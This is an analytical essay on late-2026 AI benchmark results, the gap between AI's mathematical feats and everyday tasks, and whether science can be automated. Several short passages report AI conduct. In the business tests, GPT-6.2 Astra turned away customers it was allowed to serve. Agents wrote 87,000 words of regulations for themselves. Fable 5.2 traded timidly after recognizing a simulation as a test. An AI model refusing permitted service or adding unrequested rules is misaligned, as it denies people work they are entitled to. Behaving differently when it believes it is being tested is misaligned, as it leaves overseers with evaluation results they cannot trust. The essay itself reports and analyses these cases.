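Surge AI's GDP.pdf, a different test from GDPval, tests models on professional questions about 100 long PDFs. A model passes a task only if its answer meets every criterion, and there are about 13 criteria for each PDF. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra led in September with 33.2%. A model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time, independently, would score 92% if graded by the share of criteria met, but would meet all 13 in only about a third of its attempts.

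GDPval is more forgiving than the RLI in one way, because a flawed file can win if the expert's file is worse. In the RLI, the professional's work is the standard, so flaws in that work never count as a failure. But GDPval can also be too strict, because a client might be happy with a file that loses to one made by someone with 14 years' experience. Neither test had clients decide whether to pay for the AI's work.

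Strict grading also affects how fast progress appears to be. If a model goes from meeting each of 13 criteria 80% of the time to 95%, the share of tasks it passes completely rises from about 5% to 51%. A steady improvement in quality can therefore look like a long period of little progress followed by a sudden breakthrough.

The underlying improvement does seem fairly steady, at least for written work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of how well AI performed over 6,000 text-based job tasks. They found broad, continuous progress and little sign of abrupt jumps on narrow groups of tasks. If scores on Epoch AI's rubric rise in the same way, models that now meet 65% of it could begin to pass whole tasks fairly soon, as Fable 5.1 did with basic charts.

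However, the calculation assumes that all the criteria are equally hard. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have scored their 65% on the easier ones. If the remaining criteria mostly require judgment, such as recognizing that an experiment has gone wrong, they could take much longer to meet than the first 65%.

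## Which failures closed, which lasted, and why

Models reached human level on some of these tests within months of the tests' launch, but they are still far below it on others, including some older ones.

| Test | Launch | First frontier result | Human baseline | Latest result | Time to human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% (2020, no language model) | 97% and 98% (two people) | 98.5% | under 7 years |
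| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 66% of attempts | 95.8% | about 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% | 100% (typical successful player) | 100% | about 5 months |
| Pokémon Red | early 2025 | got near the third gym | about 25 hours to finish a remake | finished | about 15 months to finish (Claude) |
| NetHack | 2024 | under 2% | none comparable | none recent | unknown |
| Slay the Spire, hardest setting | 2026 | almost no wins | 85% (top players, estimated) | 20% | not reached |
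| Earthborne Rangers | July 2026 | far below an expert's 20 objectives | median of 13 people | above that median | about 2 months |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% | 72% | 90% | 22 months |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 21% | two people finished every task | 44% | not reached |
| Vending-Bench | 2025 | $2,218 | $844 (one person) | replaced by a harder version | passed at launch |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 2025 | not given | $63,000 (estimate for a strong strategy) | $16,484 | not reached |
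| CEO-BENCH | 2026 | 3 of 16 models kept their capital | none | no newer result | unknown |
| Office shop | early 2025 | a loss | none | a profit in most weeks | unknown |
| Stockholm café | April 2026 | $4,700 in two weeks | none | under ten sales on most days | unknown |
| MMM-Bench | November 2026 | average losses of $89 to $256 | none | no newer result | unknown |
| GDPval | September 2025 | 48% wins and ties | an expert's file | 83% | about 3 months |
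| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5% | a paid professional's work | 16.1% | not reached |
| Epoch AI's tasks | February 2026 | failed every task | its standard for employees | no model met it | not reached |

"Human level" means something different in almost every row. For ARC-AGI-2, it is the 66% success rate of paid members of the public. Systems passed that in December 2025, when Poetiq reached 75% on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, The Decoder reported. For ARC-AGI-1, it is the score of two people who got 97% and 98% of the private puzzles right, according to *ARC Prize 2025*. If ARC-AGI-1 also had a 66% baseline, o3 would have passed it in December 2024, about five years after the benchmark's release.

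The five months for ARC-AGI-3 run from its launch to GPT-6 Astra's result in September. Even with the Standard harness, which discards hidden reasoning, Astra scored 62.7%, above the 48% that OpenAI estimated for an average tester on easier games. Astra matched the typical player who finished a level only with the Provider Adapter.

A test's launch date is a somewhat arbitrary point from which to measure how long a failure lasted. Hong and colleagues point out that test makers often set the difficulty to show progress over earlier AI, without much regard to how people would do. If models are already close to solving a test when it comes out, they will solve it soon after.

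However, age alone doesn't explain which failures lasted. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is five months older than ARC-AGI-3 and still open. Its July score is probably out of date, though, since *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a large gain by Fable 5.2 in November.

### Memory, eyesight and exploration

The evidence on lost memory is unusually clean because ARC Prize ran the same models with and without their earlier reasoning. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter, which keeps that reasoning, and 70.3% with the Standard harness, which doesn't. Gemini 4 Argon fell from 97.5% to 49.8%. The best Standard score was 81.2%, from Fable 5.2, so the newest models still have some trouble leaving themselves adequate notes.

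Good notes can make up for much of the lost reasoning. The agents in Frieder's competition entry kept confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files, which survived when the context window filled up. They scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using an openly available model with no internet access.

The original Vending-Bench counts against memory as a general explanation, since its agents' breakdowns had little to do with when their memory filled up.

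The explanation that models have poor vision fits Pokémon best. Claude Opus 4.5 spent weeks in an office building in the game partly because it didn't recognize a key card on the floor. But poor vision can't explain the early results on Earthborne Rangers, because models play it as text and still ran out of cards in about half as many rounds as an expert.

Weak exploration was most obvious in the spring replays of ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 4.7 discovered what two keys did but never combined them into a plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that requires the model to write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. With this harness, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored about 99% on the public games. Opus 4.8 alone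 had scored 1.5% in ARC Prize's official test.

That comparison exaggerates the effect. The public games are easier, and Zeng and colleagues used the stronger Fable 5 to rerun every game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80, then kept the better result. Even so, the jump is large enough to suggest that the models could already infer the rules but did not reliably go about it sensibly.

Better exploration does not guarantee success elsewhere. In CEO-BENCH, Fable 5 was better than chance at finding which advertising worked but went bankrupt in one of its three runs.

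### Training aimed at the test

The grid puzzles are the strongest evidence for this explanation. It would also help explain why failures on the business tests have lasted, because nobody can mass-produce realistic café simulations the way developers can mass-produce puzzles.

Earthborne Rangers counts against it, because earlier training doesn't easily account for the models' improvement between the second playthrough and the tenth.

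### Slow feedback, difficult people and risk

The café shows how slow feedback can hide a mistake, since a bad order may look reasonable until the tomatoes spoil. Yet models did well on GDPval, where they submit a file and get no feedback from the grader.

None of the models met the standard in Epoch AI's own tasks, where nobody was trying to trick them. Other people did cause much of the trouble in Anthropic's office shop, where customers talked the agent into discounts, and the CEO-BENCH run without a rival company suggests that competition matters too.

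Models often misjudged risk in the business tests. GPT-5.6 Sol bankrupted its simulated company in two runs out of three, while GPT-6.2 Astra was too cautious and turned away customers it was allowed to serve. But GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its Slay the Spire games at the base difficulty, even though a single death ends the run. Models can evidently manage risk when they know the rules and the odds are reasonably favorable.

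Some of these explanations have better evidence than others. Researchers can switch a model's memory on and off and measure the difference, but none of the business tests compares fast and slow feedback in the same shop. Memory and vision explain a good deal about the failures that closed. Slow feedback and poor judgment of risk seem to fit the lasting failures better, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Frieder's conclusion that no single improvement was decisive may well hold for the other tests too.

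### What the closed tests have in common

Most tests that models have passed have fixed rules, a definite end and quick feedback. ARC Prize's games have all three, while the café has none.

There are exceptions on both sides, though:

| | Fixed rules | Definite end | Quick feedback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire, hardest setting | yes | yes | yes | still open |
| CEO-BENCH | almost entirely | yes | partly | still open |
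| GDPval | no | yes | none | closed |
| Office shop | no | no | partly | mostly profitable |

An explanation based on room for error fits these cases somewhat better. ARC-AGI-3 has an undo key, losing a battle in Pokémon doesn't end the game, and the first eight playthroughs of Earthborne Rangers don't count. On a grid puzzle, the solver can test its rule on the examples before answering. On GDPval, a flawed file can still win if the expert's is worse. The office shop could sell some metal cubes at a loss and stay open.

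Mistakes do more damage in the tests that remain open. A few can lose the game at Slay the Spire's hardest setting. Bankruptcy ends a CEO-BENCH run, and one bad part can make a 25-hour RLI project fail.

This account explains results that were already known, so it would be more convincing if it also predicted the results of new tests. It also fits Epoch AI's pilot experiment poorly, because GPT-6 Astra could have repeated the runs that returned no answer but apparently didn't notice the mistake.

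### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) also identifies not noticing as the main weakness of Fable 5.2, the newest Claude model. Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, used the model before its release in November and called it "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". AGI here means an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do with a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

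Mollick writes that the gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. For example, he asked the model to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with 6,000 pages of reading, as something fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, with fifteen weeks of material and tests. The next included a childish game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes after Mollick pointed it out, but found none of them itself. He was unsure whether to blame the model's taste or the instructions.

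Mollick also asked Fable 5.2 for a business that would make $20,000 in a year and need 20 minutes of attention a month. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects were about to get money. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues, and estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick would have been impressed by the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped the experiment before the business opened.

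Three weeks later the same model lost an average of $203 on its five MMM-Bench businesses. The conditions were very different, but the contrast suggests that a good plan is weak evidence that a model can run the business.

In another of Mollick's experiments, Fable 5.2 led a group of agents in building 3D worlds. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026) reports that they made 328 in two days, of uneven quality. Mollick told them to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. Within days, output had dropped to about a dozen worlds a day, and the agents had written 87,000 words of regulations for themselves. They had taken a reasonable instruction much too far, and the task didn't specify when to stop.

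These are one person's impressions of hand-picked tasks, without a score or a control group. But they fit Epoch AI's results, in which models did worst when they had to infer what someone would find acceptable.

### Do scores rise together?

If all these abilities depend on one underlying ability, the lasting failures should shrink as models improve at everything else. Epoch AI has looked for such a common factor in the scores of many models.

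Models that rank high on one test tend to rank high on others, and it makes surprisingly little difference whether the tests cover the same subject. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The figure is 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

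Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, just as a ten-year-old will beat a four-year-old at both reading and running. Epoch AI warns that, for this reason, tests of models with a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captures about half of the variation. All the main tests have positive weights of similar size, including 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, and 0.27 for BALROG, the collection of games that includes NetHack. Models that did better at science questions therefore tended to do better at games.

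A strong common factor is compatible with a large generality gap, so it does not mean that the models were good at games. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a science exam, and 1%, 2% and 3% on a game. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but the best model still scores only 3% on the game.

The analysis also finds a second, weaker pattern that is only borderline significant. Some models are relatively good at agent tasks, including OSWorld and the simulated office of TheAgentCompany, but relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because the five models that show it most strongly were all versions of Claude.

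Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thinks developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence.

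Researchers have not settled how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) with another from the same year that found only one. It attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover all the relevant abilities. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to having many of them. A developer could add skills to a model one at a time without making it more general in that sense.

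More recent models show that a high overall score can hide a weaker result in one field. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on GDPx's 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, but calls it bad at software engineering.

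The general index is even less informative about the tests that models have not yet solved. Fable 5.2 topped one general index but did poorly with the vending machine, and the leaders of Epoch AI's index still fell short in Hong's tests. A general index is reasonably useful for judging which of two models is better, but it is a poor guide to whether either is good enough.

### Did the puzzles and the proofs need the same abilities?

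When ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on December 4, it linked AI's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games to the year's mathematical proofs. Faisal reports that the organizers cited the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. In their view, the proofs and the games draw on the same "capability toolkit" of goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration.

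Models mastered the games between September and November. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the mathematical results that followed within ten days in November, including the Riemann proof, proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and a series of solved conjectures in combinatorics. A 16-year-old student produced some of these results with an AI system run from a laptop.

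The idea is also plausible for reasons besides the timing. A player in an unfamiliar game and a mathematician looking for a proof both have to guess a rule, test it and remember what has already failed. A version of Case and Danger's grid-puzzle program recovers known differential equations from sparse, noisy measurements in physics, biology and business, which is a small example of one method working for both puzzles and science. Finding a new equation would probably be harder.

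Timing alone can't establish a connection between the game scores and the number of proofs, because models also got better at board games, computer chores and freelance work in the same months of 2026. Any two of these would appear to rise together. More computing power, better training or more effort by the companies could have raised both the game scores and the number of proofs without a shared ability.

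The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* observed in July that the newest models could refute a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the simple games in ARC-AGI-3. This order of events is a further problem for the idea that both need the same toolkit, because a model that can do original mathematics should then be better at simple games.

A defender of ARC Prize's view could fairly reply that the harness kept the model from using abilities it already had, since Zeng and colleagues got 95% on the public games with GPT-5.6 Sol without changing the model itself. But this reply also weakens the argument from timing. If much of the ability was already there in July, the September scores partly reflect when testers started to preserve the model's reasoning, and the match with the November proofs is less impressive.

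Comparing models released at about the same time would be a better test. If learning unfamiliar games and solving open problems rely on the same skills, the models that learn such games best should also solve the most open problems, even after allowing for their general ability. For a stronger test, a developer could train a model only on unfamiliar games and check whether it improves at mathematics.

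ARC Prize claims only that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalized them, and VentureBeat notes that people still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test what it calls the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

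## The case that science can be automated without closing the gap

Someone can accept that AI cannot yet run a café and still expect it to automate science first. Much of research may never require the abilities AI lacks, or institutions may be able to compensate for them. If neither is true, AI that does AI research may soon remove the weaknesses.

### Research that a computer can check

Much of science consists of text, code and mathematics. Models have a great deal of this material to learn from, and a computer can often check their answers. Developers can also use these checks to train the models. If plentiful material and quick checks are enough to automate a field, models could automate it even if they remain poor at bookkeeping.

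The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence for this. It dates from 1859 and concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes there are below a trillion (about 38 billion) is off by at most about 1.1 million. Few people expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

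Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who worked with Claude on the proof, contributed a great deal. Borretti (2026), in *Re*, quotes him as saying that he had planned since his student days to attack the problem decades later, and had studied every tool that might help. The method descends from Stepanov's proof of a similar statement about function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each point to be counted. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has five at every point, there are at most 20 points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero.

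Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified version of the problem, and guided the work to the right setting for it. After that, Claude "far outpaced" him. The two imitated repeated zeros with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over a million numbers, it suggested a length of a thousand, the square root. Alpöge's timeline covers only 41 days, from a related announcement by OpenAI on October 6 to the generalized hypothesis on November 16.

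People contributed less to the invariant subspace counterexample, which Anthropic released on December 2. An operator is a linear rule that moves the points of an infinite-dimensional space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every operator that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself. They found exceptions in the 1980s, but only in spaces without the ordinary geometry of lengths and angles. Claude constructed an exception in a space that has this geometry. According to Go Check Yourself, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. The formal proof is 3,753 lines long, compared with 17 million for the Riemann hypothesis.

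Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, makes the best objection. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) argues that the Riemann proof needed both an exceptional mathematician and resources that other fields lack, including the proof language Lean and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more built over several years. He expects these resources to be of little use for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics, where formal checking is hard. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, which did not carry over to much else.

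Other recent AI results weaken the point about the mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that the Riemann proof, unlike those results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise. The invariant subspace result came 12 days after the Riemann announcement, and the credited human work was mostly reading and editing. The two problems may differ greatly in difficulty, so this doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that a model can sometimes settle a famous question without a mathematician like Alpöge guiding it.

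Marcus's point about checking is stronger. Defenders of the science-first path can reply that a check need not be a formal proof. A program can pass its tests, a simulation can match measurements, and a prediction about a protein can succeed or fail in the laboratory. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". That covers much more than mathematics, but laboratory tests can take weeks and give noisy results, so they are much less useful for training than Lean.

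Even a perfect check covers only the statement as written. If the formal statement leaves out a condition, the checker will approve a proof of the wrong theorem. Go Check Yourself therefore compared every definition in the invariant subspace proof with the original problem. It also confirmed that the proof fails without the word "closed", as it should, because the statement is then false. Most sciences have no agreed formal statement to compare with the original problem.

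Some mathematicians and philosophers object that a result nobody understands is hardly science. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight. The Riemann proof currently gives them very little. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said 250,000, a figure Marcus repeats, but later called that number a joke and guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. One expert told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take the informal sketch seriously.

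This objection is a good reason not to call the work finished, but a weaker reason not to call it automated. Other researchers can rely on a certified theorem before they understand it, and understanding sometimes follows quickly. The mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction within days of the invariant subspace release.

The argument assumes that models fail at everyday tasks largely because those tasks lack quick checks and plentiful examples, and that research mostly doesn't need whatever other abilities the models lack. It would be seriously weakened if AI kept solving mathematical problems through 2027 while its contributions to biology and chemistry barely grew, even in work with good data and clear tests. In Epoch AI's pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty settings for a finding. Because that work involved only code and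 data, more errors like this would also count against the argument, though less strongly.

### Fitting the work to the model

A laboratory can adapt its working conditions to current models instead of waiting for a model that can handle ordinary ones. It can state its problems precisely, give agents good tools, keep records outside the context window and have people do the physical work. Similar changes have already made a large difference elsewhere, for example when ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra keep its earlier reasoning during games.

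Mathlib is a much larger example. People spent years putting mathematics into a form that computers could check. Marcus treats Mathlib as a reason the Riemann result won't carry over to medicine, but it could also be a model for medicine. Other fields could build shared databases, simulators and automated laboratories, although none of these would give answers as certain as Lean's.

CRISPR is a defense that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have turned its DNA-cutting enzymes into a tool for editing genes. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR after searching DNA databases for 21 hours (CNN, October 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). If every agent worked the whole time, that is about 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. The task suited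 the models well because DNA sequences are a kind of text, the databases already existed, and no agent had to keep track of a project for more than a day.

People dispute how much of the discovery to credit to the agents. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said a team there had shared unpublished work with Claude, and he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic says that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot see them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, New York Times, September 2026).

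Anthropic has addressed the possibility of a leak, but not Mestre's suspicion about guidance. If a biologist told the agents which kinds of enzymes to look for, then a person made the most important decision, although the agents carried out an enormous search. The full instructions and a record of the search would help to settle this. Specialists in Copenhagen had also picked out the system, which makes it more likely to be worth studying but makes the result less impressive as a discovery by AI. As of early October, the system's function was unknown, and determining it will probably take laboratory experiments.

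The dispute points to the main objection, that fitting the work to the model may be the hardest part of research. Somebody has to choose the question, decide where to look and recognize an interesting result. Models handled similar decisions badly in Epoch AI's office tasks, where they had to work out for themselves what would be acceptable. If every major discovery needs a person with Alpöge's preparation, AI has given the best researchers a powerful assistant but has not automated their field.

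A defender can answer that guiding an AI takes experts much less time than doing all the work themselves. If a project that used to need 1,000 hours of expert work now needs 100 hours of guidance, the same experts can run ten projects instead of one. Some of the preparation is also reusable. People wrote mathlib's definitions once, and both of Claude's famous proofs could use them.

Experts do not always guide the work, either. In August, Anthropic published a paper with a smaller result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Claude had found during a failed attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude (2026) credits Jarred Sumner with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Experts were still needed, but they came in after the discovery. According to the paper, Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, studied the result and put it in context. Anthropic says Claude itself recommended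 that a human number theorist check the work.

Mathematicians have begun to reorganize their work to accommodate AI-produced results. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Tao, who wants the profession to put less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing. Quanta Magazine reports that a new preprint server, Hexagon, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of the AI-written text they understand. Such rules let AI produce most of the results while people vouch for them, but they also give people a new job that grows with the number of results.

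This argument works only if the everyday failures come largely from the surroundings and a laboratory can control its surroundings better than a shop can. The evidence from the business tests is mixed. Anthropic's office shop improved once its agent had to research prices, but the Stockholm café's agent ordered food it could not use, even with people to do the physical work. Nobody seems to have tried giving the café agent similarly strict checks, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble a better set-up would have prevented.

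The most useful measure would be the hours of expert time each accepted discovery takes. If laboratories used many more agents and this number did not fall, the argument would be failing. Researchers could also test the argument directly by repeating the enzyme search with several groups, some expert and some not, all using the same agents and databases. If only the experts' agents found anything of interest, the results depended mostly on expert guidance.

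### Automating AI research first

Both of these arguments assume models roughly as capable as today's. In a more ambitious argument, AI has to automate only one science, AI research, where researchers write code, run experiments on computers and often measure success with a number. Automated researchers could look for ways to give models better memory, better judgment or the ability to learn from fewer examples. The improved models could then take on work in laboratories, offices and cafés.

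The Riemann proof has made this idea more popular. Yudkowsky counts making "AI better at making AI" among the tasks that can be tested and therefore improved by the same methods. Williams is more cautious, and notes that the mathematics involved seems similar to the optimization that makes models more capable. But Williams also notes that this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

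Two well-known forecasts had changed sharply before the proof came out. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its revision on November 10 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel followed on November 13 with *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

| | Earlier view | View in November 2026 | Important reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds that AI could replace the best human AI researchers before 2029 | This will likely happen in 2027, and there is a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 | An estimate that AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research |
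| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away | AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 | How quickly AI advanced in mathematics |

The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In a debate two weeks later, however, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as a median estimate for full automation.

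In both forecasts, AI matches the best AI researchers before it overtakes experts in other fields, or at about the same time. The delay is perhaps two years in Patel's forecast and could be a matter of months in the AI Futures Project's. If they are right, an AI-run café losing money in 2027 would be little evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2029.

The two forecasts rest on different evidence, so an error in the estimate for one laboratory would not affect Patel's reasoning. But neither forecast rests on evidence about everyday tasks. Mathematics advanced much faster than forecasters expected. Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July, forecasters on Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress in mathematics and perhaps in programming, but a weaker reason to distrust such forecasts about shops.

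The most serious difficulty is that automated researchers would need a way to tell whether they had fixed the remaining weaknesses. They could try a thousand training methods in a week, but if the only good test of business judgment is to run a real café for six months, they would have to wait six months for the results. Simulations are faster, but Claude Fable 5.2 recognized one as a test and traded timidly in it. Training on a simulation might also produce a model that excels at running simulated vending machines but is no better at running a real business.

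Instead of training a model to run cafés, researchers might be able to make it learn more efficiently in general, test this on many unfamiliar tasks that give quick results, and let it learn the café's business on the job, as a new manager would. Models have already begun to improve with practice at the board game Earthborne Rangers. Learning a board game over ten playthroughs may not have much in common with learning a trade over a year, though, and developers could only find out by trying.

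People can make this argument while accepting that models have a real gap in general ability. They have to assume that AI research can close the gap, and that AI can do that research while it still has the gap. The second assumption is riskier, since OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed only 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

The argument predicts that research inside the AI companies will speed up and that the gains will reach everyday work, so faster research alone would not confirm it. If agents are running most experiments at the leading laboratories by the end of 2028, but new models are improving at running real businesses and doing employers' tasks no faster than they did in 2026, automated research will be making AI better mainly at what it already did well. If agents still cannot run most of those experiments by then, and no deliberate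 slowdown explains it, the argument will have failed at an earlier step.

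## The case that automated science needs the missing abilities

People who expect generality to come first can accept all of the year's mathematical proofs, because their argument is about the rest of a researcher's work, such as choosing a question, noticing that a result looks wrong, or getting a delicate sample into the right machine. If AI can't do these things, a project can go no faster than the people who do them. These abilities also look much like the ones agents lacked in shops and offices.

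### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to research. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1/((1−f) + f/s)

Suppose a project takes humans 100 weeks, and AI does 80 weeks of that work at 100 times human speed. Those 80 weeks shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 20.8 weeks and is about 4.8 times faster. If AI does 95 weeks of the work, the project takes just under six weeks and is about 16.8 times faster.

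| Share of research time automated | AI works 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI automates 80% of the work, an infinitely fast AI would finish the whole job barely sooner than one that works 100 times as fast as people. Automating another 15% of the work would more than triple the overall speed. On this view, gaining the last few abilities would help more than further improving what AI already does well.

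The law assumes that the work stays the same, but a laboratory can sometimes change it. If the remaining 20 weeks consist mostly of waiting for plants to grow, the laboratory can start fifty projects at once. Each still takes about 21 weeks, but the laboratory gets fifty results at the end. It can also reduce the slow work itself. If AI chose experiments well enough to halve those 20 weeks, the project would take 10.8 weeks and be 9.3 times faster than at the start.

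Neither method helps much when each experiment depends on the result of the last, and running projects in parallel fails if they all need the same scarce microscope or expert. AI companies have this problem because their experiments compete for the same chips. *TastyBench* therefore describes research taste, the ability to pick the right experiment, as a "compute efficiency multiplier". A model with good taste could make progress with fewer experiments, but taste may be one of the abilities models lack.

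There is some evidence of how much AI speeds up research today. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, AI could produce a 1.9-fold speedup by doing 48% of the work at 100 times human speed, or all of it at 1.9 times human speed, so the figure doesn't establish that a bottleneck exists. METR also had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

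The closest everyday parallel is the Remote Labor Index, where one bad part can make a whole freelance project unacceptable. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but it can't show that AI is unable to do the remaining parts of research. People may just not have handed those parts over yet.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these results:

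| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Latest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code that serves models to users | not given | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better choices by people could account for some of the rise.

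The agents do worse on longer tasks, as they did on the computer jobs in OSWorld 2.0, but the drop is smaller than one would expect if errors simply added up. An agent with a 46% chance of finishing each of two shorter tasks would finish both 21% of the time, but the actual success rate on tasks about twice as long was 35%. Researchers may delegate only the long tasks that look suitable, which would make the agents seem better at long tasks than they are.

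The results by task type fit neither side's account well. Serving code had a lower success rate than monitoring training runs, even though software is supposedly a strong domain for models. Monitoring requires noticing problems, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do in Epoch AI's pilot experiment when its own settings produced empty answers. Perhaps the difference is that an agent assigned to monitor a run knows to look for them. In the pilot, Astra would have had to suspect its own work without being prompted.

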